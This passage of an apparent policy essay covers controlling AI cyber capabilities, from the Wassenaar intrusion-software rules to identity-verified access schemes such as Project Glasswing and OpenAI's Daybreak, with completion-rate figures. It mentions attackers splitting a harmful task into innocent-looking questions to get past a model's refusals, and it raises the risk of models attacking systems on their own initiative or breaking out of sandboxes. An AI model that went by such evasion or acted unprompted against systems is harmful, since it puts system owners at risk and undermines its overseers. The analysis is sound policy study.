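It would also be hard to enforce request by request, because a model given a network address usually can't determine whether it belongs to an unattended test machine or a company with staff on duty overnight. OpenAI's scheme for trusted users draws a different line. In May 2026 it allowed them to analyse malicious software and write rules for detecting attacks, but continued to block stealth, password theft and attacks on other people's systems. That line can restrict only what the model does, because writing good rules for detecting a stealthy intruder requires detailed knowledge of stealth.

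### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

Governments faced much the same problem when they tried to control trade in hacking tools. About forty countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items, mainly because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

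They defined it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to be able to extract or change data, or to change "the standard execution path of a program or process" to run instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, since that would have made criminals of victims who carried an infected laptop across a border. In export law, "technology" includes information, so the control on technology could cover a written explanation of how an exploit works.

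Security researchers objected that this definition described their jobs. Sergey Bratus, Anna Shubina and two colleagues argued in 2014 that protective products also change how running programs execute. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other tools, but no list of exemptions was likely to keep up with new techniques. When the American government published a draft of its own version in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences, and that nobody should need a licence to report a bug so that someone can fix it. Under the draft, a researcher who sent a foreign company an exploit for the company's own product would have been exporting controlled technology.

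The American government withdrew its draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share with those responsible for fixing a problem, as part of "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded tools that only deliver updates the owner has authorised. The United States brought in its version in 2022. It lets exporters send most such items to most countries without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that somebody will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

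The revised rules may exempt an exploit that a researcher sends to the company that can fix the flaw, but control the same exploit if it goes to a broker. The negotiators started by describing a kind of software and ended up with rules that depend on the recipient and the purpose, which a model cannot determine if it sees only the text of a request.

### Approving users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes verifying who users are, for example by checking their identity or professional certificates. A model that judges a request by its text alone will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. Users can also invent a harmless purpose, or split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, as the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude. Verified credentials are harder to fake than a stated purpose.

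In Wybitul's scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users must provide for each. An identity check, which costs under $2 per person, might be enough for moderate risks, while greater risks might require an official certificate. A classifier then checks each answer. If the answer falls into a category the user isn't authorised to access, the system refuses it or, in doubtful cases, records it for review.

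The argument is strongest for requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Users lose nothing, since those who complete the check get an answer and the rest are refused as before. Safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough. Requiring proof for answers that are now freely available would burden users more. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The figure for security could be much higher if the classifier treated ordinary debugging as sensitive. Wybitul also admits that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that are essential for harmless work, which is true of much security knowledge.

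In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the year's most selective access scheme. Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

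OpenAI set out to approve far more people, announcing in April that it was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective criteria such as identity checks.

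In August OpenAI reorganised access into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models without the external software that screens security requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits, each model completed:

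| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures mostly measure the models' willingness to do the work. Removing the external screening made almost no difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses such requests. On ExploitBench, where the models did attempt the work, GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. So OpenAI's public model has much of the ability that the company reserves for approved users.

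Wybitul thought that separate models would resist attack well because the public model would lack the unauthorised knowledge. OpenAI's separate models don't have this advantage, because someone who stole GPT-5.6 Sol, or found a reliable way around its refusals, would also get the knowledge. Removable modules might eventually let a developer both check users and keep the knowledge out of the public model.

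By the end of the year, the leading companies had all moved towards approving users. OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber to a few Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow within weeks. Shao reports that Google was giving vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its security restrictions. Anthropic was taking applications as well as choosing partners. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says vetted defenders can use Mythos 5.2 through the company's trusted access programmes. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes putting the earlier Mythos 5 into a product that scans customers' code.

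### Who decides, and what approval can't do

Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to Project Glasswing soon after it began, in an essay republished on Schneier on Security as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and that it made sense to let the largest software companies repair their products first. But they objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first, and that if it missed a flaw in a hospital's software, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. They also argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. They expected the model to be weakest on unusual software, such as medical devices and industrial controls, where an attacker with specialist knowledge could compensate for its weakness.

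They asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic has since addressed some of these concerns by publishing figures on false alarms and admitting more kinds of organisation, but it still chooses the organisations and decides which figures to publish.

Wider access would be fairer but harder to keep secure. If each approved organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Anyone running a scheme of that size has to assume that some approved users are criminals, and rely on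 catching them.

Catching them requires monitoring what users do. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and may limit access for customers who don't want it to keep records of their requests. Defenders may therefore have to reveal flaws in their systems to an AI company. Wybitul lists surveillance and leaks among the risks of linking requests to real identities, and suggests ways to keep records that preserve privacy.

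Governments could take over the decision, but the June directive was a poor model for how to do it. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness, since it would exclude a foreign maintainer of Linux and admit an American criminal. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Schneier and Lie expect regulation after long consultation.

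Approving users protects against the wrong people using a model. It does little about a model that attacks systems on its own initiative, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run them in isolated environments without access to the open internet, review their actions and test the sandbox regularly. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI also says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Even an approved user with good intentions depends on that training and on the sandbox, while using a model that would show more skill at breaking out than an ordinary user's model.
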